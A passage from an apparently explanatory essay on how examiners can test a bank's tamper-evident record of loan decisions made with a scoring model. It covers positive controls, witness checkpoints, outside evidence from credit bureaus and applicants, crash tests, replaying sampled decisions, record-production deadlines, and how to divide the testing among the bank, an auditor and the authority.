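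Positive controls are easy here. The examiner makes four copies of the export and damages each one differently:

- change one income;
- remove a record from the middle;
- cut off the last ten records;
- change one income and recompute every later hash.

The verifier should reject the copy with the changed income and the one with the missing middle record. It will accept the shortened copy until the examiner also gives it the witness's checkpoint. The same is true of the recomputed copy, which is the kind of log a dishonest bank would hand over.

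The examiner gets old checkpoints directly from the witness and asks the bank to prove that today's log is consistent with each one. The bank also proves that each sampled record was in the log at the earliest checkpoint that covers it. As a control, the bank's test system sends the witness a log with an altered old record, and the witness must refuse to sign.

The bank can still pass this test if the witness colludes with it, or if the bank altered the record before the first checkpoint. The newest records may have no checkpoint yet. In Shaw's exports, up to several hundred were uncovered at a time. The examiner should count these records, copy them and compare the copy with the log after the next checkpoint.

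### Matching the log with evidence from outside

The examiner should check that each recorded refusal matches the letter the applicant received, and also start from a set of letters and check that each one has a record in the log. Only the second check can reveal missing decisions, and only if the letters come from somewhere other than the bank's own list of customers.

For the refused loan, the credit bureau is a convenient source because the bank asked it for the applicant's debts. The bureau can give the supervisor a list of the bank's enquiries, and a computer can match the whole list against the log. An enquiry with no logged decision may have an innocent explanation, such as a withdrawn application, but the bank has to provide that explanation. The bureau may not have the applicant's stated income, so the examiner needs the applicant's copy of the form or a payslip to check it.

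Writing to applicants takes more work. If one in three replies, the examiner has to send 897 letters to get 299 answers. People with a grievance may be more likely to reply, which helps the examiner find problems but means the answers are no longer a random sample.

Totals can also reveal missing records. Article 15 of the EU regulation requires a firm's transaction reports, taken together, to reflect every change in its own and its clients' positions. A bank's recorded approvals should likewise add up to the money it paid out in loans. The totals wouldn't reveal a missing refusal, because the bank pays out nothing when it refuses a loan.

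The supervisor can also submit test applications, much as tax officers make test purchases. For example, it could apply with a stated income of 31,000, keep the refusal letter and ask for the record a year later. This tests the whole path from application to retrieved record, since the supervisor knows what the record should contain. A bank could cheat by recognising the test applications and recording only those correctly. Undercover purchases in Germany are hard for shopkeepers to recognise, whereas Austrian shopkeepers can tell that a zero-euro receipt is for an inspector. Undercover loan applications are harder to arrange than purchases because a fictitious applicant needs an identity and a credit history, so the supervisor would need clear legal authority and the credit bureau's help.

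Outside evidence exists only if someone issues it. The DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, wants shops to issue receipts only on request, and points out that officials could still make test purchases. Most customers would then have no receipt, though officials could still get one. A supervisor that wants to use applicants' letters as evidence should make sure that every letter contains a receipt for the record.

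### Crashing the recorder under load

The bank sets up a copy of its production system, and test clients send applications to the copy and keep their own lists of the answers. The examiner kills the database, cuts the network or fills the disk, then restores the system. The examiner then stops the recorder so that it can't add late records, and compares the log with the clients' lists.

A crash test on a nearly idle system is almost certain to pass, because an answer is unlikely to be sent close enough to the crash to be lost. In Shaw's control, clients had received every lost decision between 2 milliseconds before the kill command and 75 milliseconds after it. At 30 requests a second, two or three answers fall within that 77-millisecond window. At one application a minute, the examiner would need about 780 crashes to expect one answer in the window.

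The number of crash tests also matters, and the sampling formula applies with crashes in place of records. If five crashes lose no records, the examiner can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a fault that loses records in at least 45% of crashes. To rule out a fault that loses records in 5% of crashes, the examiner needs 59 crashes with no losses.

Testing with a full disk is also useful because it causes a slower failure. When Shaw left only 512 KB of space for evidence, Oathpost kept making decisions for a few seconds until the space ran out, then refused every request.

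A bank could cheat most easily by giving the test system safer settings than the production system. The examiner should therefore read the production settings without warning, particularly the one that makes the database write each record to disk before confirming it. For the positive control, the bank switches that setting off, and the test must detect lost decisions. The examiner should also insert a duplicate record and an invented one, which Shaw's control left out.

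### Replaying the sample

The examiner replays the bank's code for each sampled record and then reruns the model on the recorded request. If the two steps together take a minute per loan, 299 loans take about five hours, so computing time is rarely a reason to use a smaller sample. The examiner investigates each difference beyond the tolerance, and the bank has to show its cause, for example by reproducing the difference on an unaltered record.

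Planted alterations should have different expected results:

| Planted alteration | Pipeline replay | Model re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the income | Must find it | Finds nothing, because the recorded request is unchanged |
| The income, the ratio and the request to the model | Finds nothing | Must find it |
| All of these and the score, consistently | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

If the bank's staff report the consistent alteration as a replay failure, something is wrong with the test. They may have compared the planted record with the original instead of running the code.

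The controls would also catch a bank that supplied a replay program that ignores its input and prints the recorded result. Such a program would match every record in the log, but it would also match the planted records and so fail the control. A bank that has forged its records consistently doesn't need such a program, because a genuine replay would reproduce the forged results.

### Timing the production of records

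The examiner sends the positions of the sampled records without warning and notes when the bank delivers the records. FINRA explains that US brokers need facilities for producing their records immediately, but the rule sets no deadline in hours, so the examiner must set a reasonable one. JPMorgan's brokerage admitted in 2021 that it had violated the rules on preserving and promptly producing records, and paid 125 million dollars in a case that the SEC brought over staff communications.

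As a control, the examiner also requests the record at a position beyond the end of the log. The bank should answer that no such record exists. If it delivers one, a person or system is creating records on request.

A short deadline makes it harder to rewrite papers by hand, as the barred audit partner did. It does little to stop a bank from using software that can generate a consistent record in seconds, and a bank that altered its records last year can deliver them as fast as one that didn't. Quick production is therefore evidence that a bank can retrieve its records, but only weak evidence that they are unaltered.

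### Who should run the tests

The bank can run the tests most often and at the lowest cost, and its engineers know how to crash a system without harming customers. Article 15 relies on firms to run their own tests. JPMorgan's own staff discovered the deleted messages, so internal checks can find accidents. But the firm then told only one of eight SEC teams that the loss affected them, and a bank that has altered its records has even less reason to report what it finds. A bank's own tests are useful for detecting software faults and tampering by a lone administrator.

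An outside auditor can build skill across many banks and examine confidential models without publishing them. The auditor can also insist on positive controls that a bank's engineers would find tedious. But the bank usually chooses and pays the auditor, and auditors sometimes alter records that their own inspectors will review, as in the KPMG case. An auditor's report should therefore include the test data and the results of the controls, so that the authority can repeat part of the work.

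The authority can arrive unannounced, demand data from credit bureaus and punish a refusal. It has no commercial reason to please the bank. But it may lack engineers who can rerun a large model, and a crash test it orders could disrupt the bank's service. It can also leak confidential information, as the PCAOB did when KPMG obtained its inspection lists.

It seems best to divide the work among the bank, the authority and an auditor. The bank can run the crash tests and attacks on the lock every few months, with an auditor present and using controls the auditor chose. The authority should draw the sample, collect the checkpoints directly from the witness and obtain the outside evidence itself, because these steps provide little assurance if the bank controls them. An auditor can run the replay for the authority, provided the authority plants the altered records and doesn't tell the auditor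 which ones they are.
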